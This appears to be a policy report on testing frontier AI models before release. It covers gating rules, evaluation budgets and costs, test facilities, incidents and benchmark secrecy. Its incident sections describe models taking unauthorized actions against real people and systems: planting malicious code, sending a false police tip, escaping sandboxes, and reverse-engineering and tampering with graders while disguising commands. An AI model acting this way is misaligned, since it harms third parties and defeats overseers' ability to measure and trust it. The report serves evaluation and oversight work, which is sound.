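As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the EU requires a model to pass a test before a company can host it. In an executive order of June 2026, the US government asked developers to submit models for review but did not require them to (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline that month applied to finished models, not to the companies hosting them.

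The United States has come closest to this with proposed rules about who the customer is. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The consultation closed that April, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step since. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the government control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export, but the Senate has not passed it.

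The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without it, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they may not import (BIS, 2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work among them. Chip suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. Chips already installed can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote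 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Much of this would be useful to a release gate, which would also need customer checks and a way to measure computing power and add it up across linked sites. But the rule doesn't depend on which model a customer runs or how that model did in a test. An American company can rent any number of chips for a model that nobody outside the company has examined, while a Chinese company may need a licence for a harmless one. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and had pressed for the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new powers.

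Chip companies can impose conditions of their own. Nvidia has said it will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A manufacturer could in principle also make test certificates a condition of sale, although it would be turning away some of its largest customers.

### Models and uses that the gate would miss

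The scheme works best when one company develops the model and an unrelated company hosts it. Google does both, using its own data centres and some chips it designs itself. Heim and colleagues say that the rules should cover such internal supply, because otherwise a developer could escape them by not calling itself a customer. But the people checking the certificate would then work for the company that wanted to release the model. Receipts would not solve this if the company also controlled the chips and the signing keys. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* acknowledges that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole process. An outside inspector or an independently made chip could help, but developers are moving away from Nvidia, their main outside supplier. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing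 agreements with leading developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

A developer might instead move the model to a host in a country with no such rule. Heim and colleagues consider this a serious threat to their proposal and think addressing it requires international agreement. The United States could act alone to some extent by making a test certificate a condition of using American-controlled chips in foreign hands, over which its November rule already claims authority. Britain has no comparable power over foreign data centres, and American power weakens wherever a host can buy good chips from another supplier. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced the larger set of rules that included this control.

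Models with downloadable weights are even harder to control. The gate could stop a large cloud company from serving an uncertified open-weight model to millions of people, which would limit its commercial use, but it could not stop someone from running a copy on a private machine. Fine-tuning a model also changes its hash, so a blocklist of dangerous models' hashes would be easy to evade. A list of approved hashes would be harder to evade, but only on machines that check it. The rule would therefore have to cover publishing the weights as well as hosting them.

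A hosting rule could in principle cover a developer's internal use of a model, which a rule about public release cannot. But a company running thousands of copies of an untested model to write its code or do its research would look to a cloud provider much like any other large inference job. Developers also run a lot of inference while training and testing, so the provider could not treat heavy inference as proof of wrongdoing. The authority could require a certificate for all large-scale inference, but developers would then need certificates for the unfinished snapshots they use during training. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act applies to models used internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail what this means for how developers run them.

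Developers often revise their models after testing, and any change to the weights produces a new hash. Requiring a full test for every new hash would delay repairs as well as risky upgrades. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after Amazon's report would have had to wait for approval while the flaw remained. But if developers could decide which changes were minor, they could turn a tested model into a much more capable one through a series of small updates. An authority could let developers add safeguards at once and report them afterwards. It could require a short repeat test for any change to the weights, and a full test once the total computing power spent on changes passed a limit. It would still have to check that new safeguards did not weaken old ones.

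## Who pays for and hosts the tests

A verifying body needs chips, money to pay for them and a safe place to run the model. With too little computing power, it can miss a danger that appears only after dozens of attempts or many hours of work.

### How the budget changes the result

Testers usually give a model a fixed number of tokens for each task and record a failure if it runs out. The record doesn't show whether the model was incapable of the task or had almost finished it.

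The number of attempts also affects what a tester can conclude. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail a task ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so after ten straight failures the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that high. After 100 straight failures, the same calculation lowers that rate to about 3%.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of larger token budgets. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks and added AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models. Each model had five attempts at every task. In the five main sets, it had another five with feedback from the software on whether each answer was right. Models could submit many answers in one attempt, and when a model's working memory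 filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each model had used when it first gave its best answer, so they could work out its score at any smaller budget.

The table shows how much the average score rose when they went beyond the budget that testers normally use.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
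|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

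The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and medical advice offers few such checks.

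McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for any correct answer in an attempt, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests. This difference matters to a patient who has to choose between several pieces of advice, but much less to a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked.

Small token budgets understate a model's ability most in hacking tests. AISI's suite of short hacking tasks asks a model to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the suite, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. AISI also has a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about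 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI summarises these results as a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress looked about 60% faster with the larger budget.

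The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a government is most worried about.

A pass mark for release is therefore incomplete without a token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the law blocked the release of any model that succeeded more than 10% of the time, the tester could decide the outcome by choosing the budget.

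Larger token budgets help only up to a point. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. Extra tokens also don't help when a test is too easy. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite with only 2.5 million tokens each.

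AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the amount of computing power beyond which adding more does not let a model complete new tasks. A tester that uses less can conclude only that the model is at least as capable as its score indicates.

### What a large test costs

Suppose a tester sets 200 tasks, allows 10 attempts at each and gives every attempt 5 million tokens at an average price of $10 per million. The test would use 10 billion tokens and cost $100,000. With 100 million tokens per attempt, which AISI has used for its longest hacking exercises, it would cost $2 million.

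Published costs are mostly lower. AISI paid an average of about $10 for each attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At that average, 2,000 attempts would cost about $20,000, compared with $1 million at the illustrative price. Some attempts end well before the limit. At every step, a model also processes much of its earlier work again, and developers charge the lower input price for that text, often with a further discount for repetition.

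Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes prices that AISI published in July 2026 for a single attempt of 100 million tokens. The table applies these prices to the same 2,000 attempts.

| Model or price | One attempt | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $2,380 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $92,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | $170,000 |
| Illustrative price | $1,000 | $2 million |
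| Mythos Preview, with every token at the output price | $12,500 | $25 million |

The bottom row is an upper limit, as Crosley points out, because it prices every token as output and most would not be. If all the tokens were input, billed at the list price, each attempt would still cost $2,500. Pre-release testers need to examine the newest models, which tend to be the most expensive.

The total cost grows when testers have to cover several subjects, test the model with and without safeguards, and repeat the work on a later snapshot. They can save money by starting with a smaller token budget. In the illustrative example, a tester could run all 200 tasks at the smaller budget for $100,000, then rerun only the 40 most informative unsolved tasks at 100 million tokens per attempt for another $400,000. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable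 enough.

Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At small budgets the figure is high because almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point gives a tester a sensible place to stop and a rough idea of what an attack would cost a criminal.

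Speed can be a tighter limit than money. The tester would have to process about 165,000 tokens per second, day and night, to finish the $2 million version in a 14-day review. A developer could make the full test impossible without refusing anything, by limiting how many requests the tester can send.

### Who has the money and the chips

Developers have most of the computing power. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. Such credits let a non-profit run tests it could not otherwise afford, but they also create a conflict of interest and let the company being tested decide how thorough the test can be.

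Few public figures are available for the two government institutes. AISI has far more money than CAISI, but a budget for staff, research and grants is a poor guide to how many tokens a testing team can use. AISI's published experiments are a better guide. The five main sets in the study by McFadyen and colleagues included 23,880 attempts, with a combined limit of about 329 billion tokens. Many attempts ended early, so AISI used fewer tokens than that, but it can clearly run tests larger than the $2 million example, at least on models already on sale.

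CAISI gave no budget or computing figures when it announced its May 2026 agreements with developers. It said that evaluators from across the government can take part, so its testing may not be limited by its own staff and machines. But those agencies have their own work, and a developer facing a deadline cannot count on their help.

### Four places to run a test

Testing an agent requires hosting both the model and the sandbox where the model's commands take effect. The developer often runs the model on its own servers while the tester runs the sandbox, so each side sees and controls only part of what happens.

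| Arrangement | Who can watch | Who can limit or stop the test | Who bears the security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's public interface | The developer sees requests and answers, and the tester sees the sandbox | The developer can cut off access, and the tester can end a run | The tester for the sandbox, the developer for the model and the account |
| Developer's premises | The developer sees everything, including the questions | The developer | Mainly the developer, though the tester's questions may leak |
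| Tester's own or classified cluster | The tester | The tester, once it has the weights | The developer if the weights leak, the tester for any harm the model does |
| Secure enclave | Each side sees only what both have agreed to release | The machine's owner, or either side by withholding its key | Both sides if the chip or the testing software has a flaw |

The public interface is the cheapest arrangement because the tester needs no chips of its own to run the model. The developer can still give the tester's account special permissions, such as access without safeguards, and can later withdraw them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after models acted against real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which it let the tests resume, which include using a sealed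 sandbox by default and watching every run as it happens. The conditions are sensible, but the company under test wrote them and decided when testing could restart.

Testers working on the developer's premises can examine material that the company would never send out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer also supplies the machines, so it can decide how many the testers get. Testing on the developer's premises does not guarantee containment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

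A tester with its own cluster can keep its questions secret and run them as often as its chips allow. Governments need a similar setup for tests based on secret knowledge of weapons, because they cannot show those tests to a developer's staff. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, although CAISI did not say in its announcement whether developers hand over the weights. If they do, the government has to guard one of the developer's most valuable files, and a theft would hurt the developer far more than the tester.

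A report by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, examined the security of outside testing. It found that testers' access varies widely between companies and countries, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Developers therefore have to judge each tester's security afresh, which takes time and gives them an easy reason to refuse access.

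A secure enclave would run the test inside the sealed part of a chip, described earlier. The developer would send in encrypted weights, and the tester would send in encrypted questions. Each side would release its decryption key only after the chip proved which testing software it was running. Only the agreed results would come out, so the developer would not see the questions and the tester would not see the weights.

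This setup suits a quiz better than a hacking exercise. If only a score comes out, nobody can watch what the model does while it works, so there would need to be a monitor inside the enclave that could raise an alarm and stop the run. It is also hard here to seal a large model across many chips. For now, most testers have to choose between relying on the developer's servers and persuading the developer to share the weights.

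### When a test causes harm

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open so that the models could download tools and work as a human attacker would.

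In ten of the runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project and made fake accounts to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

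AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the actions had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic, because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended limits. This mistake was only part of the cause, since the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

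Anthropic had reported a different failure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into real computer systems because an outside partner's supposedly sealed sandbox had an open internet connection. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, which may have made them more likely to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic traced the earliest case to April but began the review that uncovered it only on 23 July.

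Tests that have nothing to do with hacking can also reach real systems. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted real government forms, used a flaw they had found to run commands on a university's server, and accessed public data that normally costs money. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police filtered out the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

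Claude bypassed safeguards in a number of cases, many of which began with an unclear or impossible task. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked reliably. It also dropped some public tests or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

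### What a testing facility needs

A facility should start with a closed network. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the model's interface, and to check it before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins. A single barrier is not enough, since the partner's open connection went unnoticed for months.

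Testers also need to state the limits of the exercise and confirm that the model can solve it without breaking them. Instructions help only if the model tries to follow them. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that when AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person outside the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. AISI (2026) concluded in its follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

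Someone has to be able to stop a run while it is happening. People cannot read 200 billion tokens, so a second model has to do most of the monitoring and block suspicious commands before they take effect. The cost examples above do not include the computing power this monitor uses. Brief human checks of the transcripts after the test would not have stopped either the AISI incident or the police tip.

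Each run should start from a clean environment. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. That made the incident worse. It also weakens the measurement, because the calculation from ten failures in a row assumes that the attempts are independent, and they aren't if one agent can help the next.

Closing the network can also make a test understate what a model could do in a criminal's hands, because real attackers use the internet. A facility can recover some of the realism by copying software libraries and websites into the sandbox, or by using another model to simulate the outside world. AISI used simulations in September 2026 to study the same kind of attack and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But copying libraries and websites takes staff and time, and a model may fail because something it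 needed was left out.

A small non-profit may be able to pay for the tokens but not for a replica of the internet and a security team that answers alarms at night. It could rent space in a shared government facility, but the government could then watch or stop its tests.

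## Tests the developer has not seen

A test result can be worthless if the developer knew the questions beforehand, even if the tester had plenty of computing power and a secure network. Testers therefore want held-out evaluations, in which the developer has not seen the questions, tasks or grading and cannot train on them. Keeping a test secret is hard because the developer usually hosts the model during the test and wants to know the score afterwards.

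### Why a known test loses value

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's small diesel cars had been breaking the Clean Air Act. Since 2008, the company had been selling cars whose software recognised the official test and cut emissions while it lasted. On the road, they polluted more than the law allowed. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) opens with this case and adds reports that Fiat's emission controls turned off after 22 minutes of driving, two minutes longer than the German test.

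The regulators had access to the cars and could have driven them anywhere. But a test can cover only a few of the infinitely many driving conditions a car can meet, and the manufacturers knew which ones would be tested. People can also tailor their work to a known test without cheating. American schools, for example, narrowed their teaching to the subjects in standardised tests, and Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that people can come to treat a measure of quality as its definition.

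They also prove a lemma about it. Take a task with infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible answers, and let *S* be the finite set of inputs in the test. Then there is a model that gets every question in *S* right and everything else wrong. If *μ(S)* is the share of real-world inputs that happen to be in the test, the model's error rate in the real world is

*1 − μ(S)*

The proof defines a model that answers correctly on *S* and incorrectly everywhere else. If the test questions make up a millionth of what users ask, this model scores 100% on the test and fails 99.9999% of the time in use.

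Nobody would build that model, but the lemma shows that a perfect score proves nothing about untested inputs if the developer could have built the model around the test. Ordinary statistics offers much better guarantees, but only when the model is independent of the questions. Hiding the questions is easier for a regulator than policing how the developer built the model, which would require confirming that the developer never tried a design outside an agreed class.

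In a test of dangerous capability, the developer may want a low score. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse them or answer them wrongly, while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. An accidental leak has the opposite effect, because a model trained on the answers looks more dangerous than it is. A tester that suspects a leak therefore can't correct for it by lowering every score.

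### Fresh tests, one-time tests and secure tests

Buchsbaum and colleagues describe three ways to stop a developer from fitting a model to the test. The simplest is to write a new random test after the developer has submitted the model, but this is laborious. In their example of a system that detects pedestrians, somebody would have to create and label a new set of scenes for every test. For hacking exercises, building a realistic simulated company network can take far longer than labeling a photograph.

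A one-time test spreads that cost by examining everyone on the same day. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, needed only seven versions to test 1.8 million students in 2017. When many candidates sit a test at once, some will pass by luck, but the examiner can allow for this by raising the bar. With 20 models, for instance, the examiner can keep the overall chance of a false pass to 5% by setting the bar so that each model has only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. However, each extra date needs a new test, and a developer that finishes its model in March will not want to wait until June.

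A secure test hides its questions so that the tester can reuse them. They are hardest to hide from whoever runs the model. Testing through a developer's API gives the developer every prompt in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out. Developers can promise by contract not to keep the prompts, but the prompts could still end up in the next model's training data by accident. The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

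Cryptography can let a developer and a tester compute a model's score without revealing the model or the test to each other. Buchsbaum and colleagues tried this approach with a lender's model for predicting the return on a loan. Three servers worked on scrambled data, which hid the customer's details from the lender and the model from the customer. The calculation took 15.4 seconds for a model made of 32 small decision trees, and the time grows in proportion to the model's size. A frontier model has billions of weights and produces its answers one token at a time, so this method would be far too slow.

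The sealed areas of modern chips are much faster. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that Google used one to test a Gemini model on questions Google could not see. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, inside an Nvidia H100. The questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which supplied prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Sealing the computation added less than 5% to its cost. A 2024 trial of the same approach with AISI and Anthropic had used GPT-2, which was already long outdated, and five rows of a biology dataset.

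The pilot also involved secret code. A developer may not want to reveal how its software runs the model, and a tester may not want to reveal how it grades, but either side's program could secretly send out the other's data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything out of the sealed area. Both sides must approve the code before it runs. Whoever rents the machine can also turn it off but has no other extra power.

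This protects the questions only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not work together to break the seal. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the tester relied more on the chip makers than it would have with an unrelated host. The pilot used only written prompts, so it did not try the harder case of a hacking exercise.

Governments can ask developers to submit their models for testing. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first three tasks, so the programme does not yet cover the dangers that matter most for a release. NIST (2026) will provide common data and scoring methods, which should make results easier to compare.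 The US government has gone further with its benchmark for hacking ability, which it has classified.

### What a score gives away

Even if no one at the company ever sees a question, the scores reveal something about the test. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model's true accuracy is 50%. Its score will vary by luck, with a standard error of

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035*

or about 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose the developer submits 100 versions of the model, all equally good, and announces the best result. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the developer can expect to report about 59%. On new questions, the winning version would go back to 50%.

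| Equally good versions submitted | Expected inflation with 200 questions | Expected inflation with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 27 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

These figures assume that each version's luck is independent of the others'. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

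A developer can raise its test score more by combining versions of a model than by picking the best one, and it needs only their scores, not the questions. Suppose every question has two possible answers and all 100 versions are guessing, although each version always gives the same answer to the same question. The developer discards the versions that scored below half and uses the majority answer of the rest. The combined model should score about 65% on those 200 questions, but 50% on any others.

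The easiest remedy is to limit how many versions a developer can submit. If the pass mark in the example were 55%, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would pass by luck about 9% of the time. A developer that submitted three such versions would have about a 25% chance of at least one passing, and with ten the chance would be about 61%. The limit has to apply to the developer and its partners together, or the developer could submit more versions under other names.

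Testers can also give less feedback. A developer that hears only "pass" or "fail" cannot tell which of two failing versions came closer to passing. But it also learns little about what to repair, and a tester that has found a way to get dangerous weapons advice from a model ought to explain it. Testers can avoid this conflict by keeping two sets of questions, one to discuss with the developer in full and the other to use only for the decision.

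Buchsbaum and colleagues adapt a more ambitious remedy, the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. The tester adds random noise to each model's score, compares the result with the pass mark and announces only whether the model passed. Because the noise is larger than the effect of any one test case, the announcement reveals very little about any of them. With *n* test cases, the tester can examine on the order of *n*² models, ignoring logarithmic terms, even if the developer adjusts each model in response to the previous result. The announced result will very probably be correct for a model well above or below the pass mark, but a model close to the mark could pass or fail.

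The guarantee requires a very large test. If the tester accepts an uncertain zone of 10 points on either side of the pass mark and wants to be 90% sure of every result outside it, the theorem requires about six million test cases, whereas a hacking test may have a few hundred. The theorem holds even for a developer that does everything possible to exploit the answers, so noise and pass-or-fail feedback can still help in a smaller test, but the tester can't cite the theorem to support the result. A developer that narrowly failed would also want to know whether the noise was to blame, which makes a secret test even harder to contest.

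Most testers will find it more practical to rotate their questions than to write a completely new test for each release. A tester with 200 questions could retire the oldest 50 after each release and write 50 new ones, so that no question is used for more than four releases. The overlap also helps testers detect leaks, because a model that does much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty has probably seen the old ones. Rotation takes less work than a new test, but someone has to keep writing good questions for as long as the programme lasts.

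With any of these methods, the tester can still publish the test's subjects, its rules and a few examples, so that an honest developer can prepare. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own measures rather than check the ones a company has picked, and that they should protect their measures from gaming.

### How leaks have affected real benchmarks

A researcher can estimate how far a public benchmark has leaked into training data by writing a new version of it. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of the same difficulty and gave models both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The leading models of the time did almost as well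 on the new problems, so even if they had seen the old ones, they could also do the arithmetic.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which showed that the inflation of test scores grows with both the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. The frontier models' good results on the rebuilt arithmetic test are therefore weak reassurance about larger models and harder subjects. Developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, but they can't easily filter out paraphrases or questions they don't know are in a test.

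The earlier example of private versions resembles a real case on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to Trask and colleagues, Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that one frontier developer had tested 27 private versions there and then published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions took a 200-question test, luck alone would raise the top score by about 7 points. That figure does not apply to the Arena, where the effect of luck depends on the number of votes and the versions probably differed in quality. Part of the winner's lead may have been real, but readers who saw only the winner could not tell how much. A tester could reduce the problem by publishing how many versions each developer submitted. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still called this kind of benchmark hacking urgent.

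The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had access to the questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but their agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has both the questions and the solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

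In a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch admits that it should have insisted on telling its contributors, and says that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A developer could keep the promise Epoch described and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can raise a score without any training, as the arithmetic above shows. Neither of these pages contains evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders, including rival developers who were scored on the same test without the same access, had to take its word.

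The holdout set that followed was also less secret than it first sounded. The statement called it "unseen" by OpenAI, but Epoch AI's own page said that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. This stops a company from training on Epoch's answers, but one with good mathematicians could still work out its own answers or write practice problems on the same topics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* counts 290 of the 300 base problems and 48 of a further 50 harder ones as private, meaning that the public cannot see them, although OpenAI has access to some.

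By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared that tier saturated. Its scores can no longer distinguish the best models, whether or not developers have seen the questions. But developers still have the most money to spend on new benchmarks, and the next one may measure something a government wants to consider when deciding on a model's release.

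### When the model tries to learn the test

Testers now have to hide some of their material from the model as well as from the developer. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards.

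The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. But they could download software packages from an internal server, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for other agents and use the server to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

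Much of this effort went into finding out how OpenAI scored the test. ExploitGym's code was public, and within hours the agents had used it to work out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the published paper describes a further check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, so the agents reasoned that a flag alone would not be enough. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and broke into Hugging Face partly hoping to see how the check had treated other attempts. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, so the flags the agents already had would apparently have counted.

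OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had more time and data, but it was investigating itself. The outside team took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from the team's report. The disagreement matters for test design, because keeping the answers secret would not have stopped an agent that wanted to know how the scorer worked.

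Some agents did reach the grader later. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Agents had also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where a future model could encounter it in training. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had disguised a command it was running. The disguises were small, but testers who check transcripts for cheating need to know that the transcripts are accurate.

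The grader and the records of what the agent did therefore belong on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The grader also has to grade correctly. OpenAI's private grader differed from the public one, which misled the agents, but the difference made the private grader easier to satisfy by cheating. Any scores from these runs would not have distinguished models that could exploit the software from models that could find the flag some other way.

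OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. The company now requires this monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Testers can help by giving models a way to report a broken task without losing marks.

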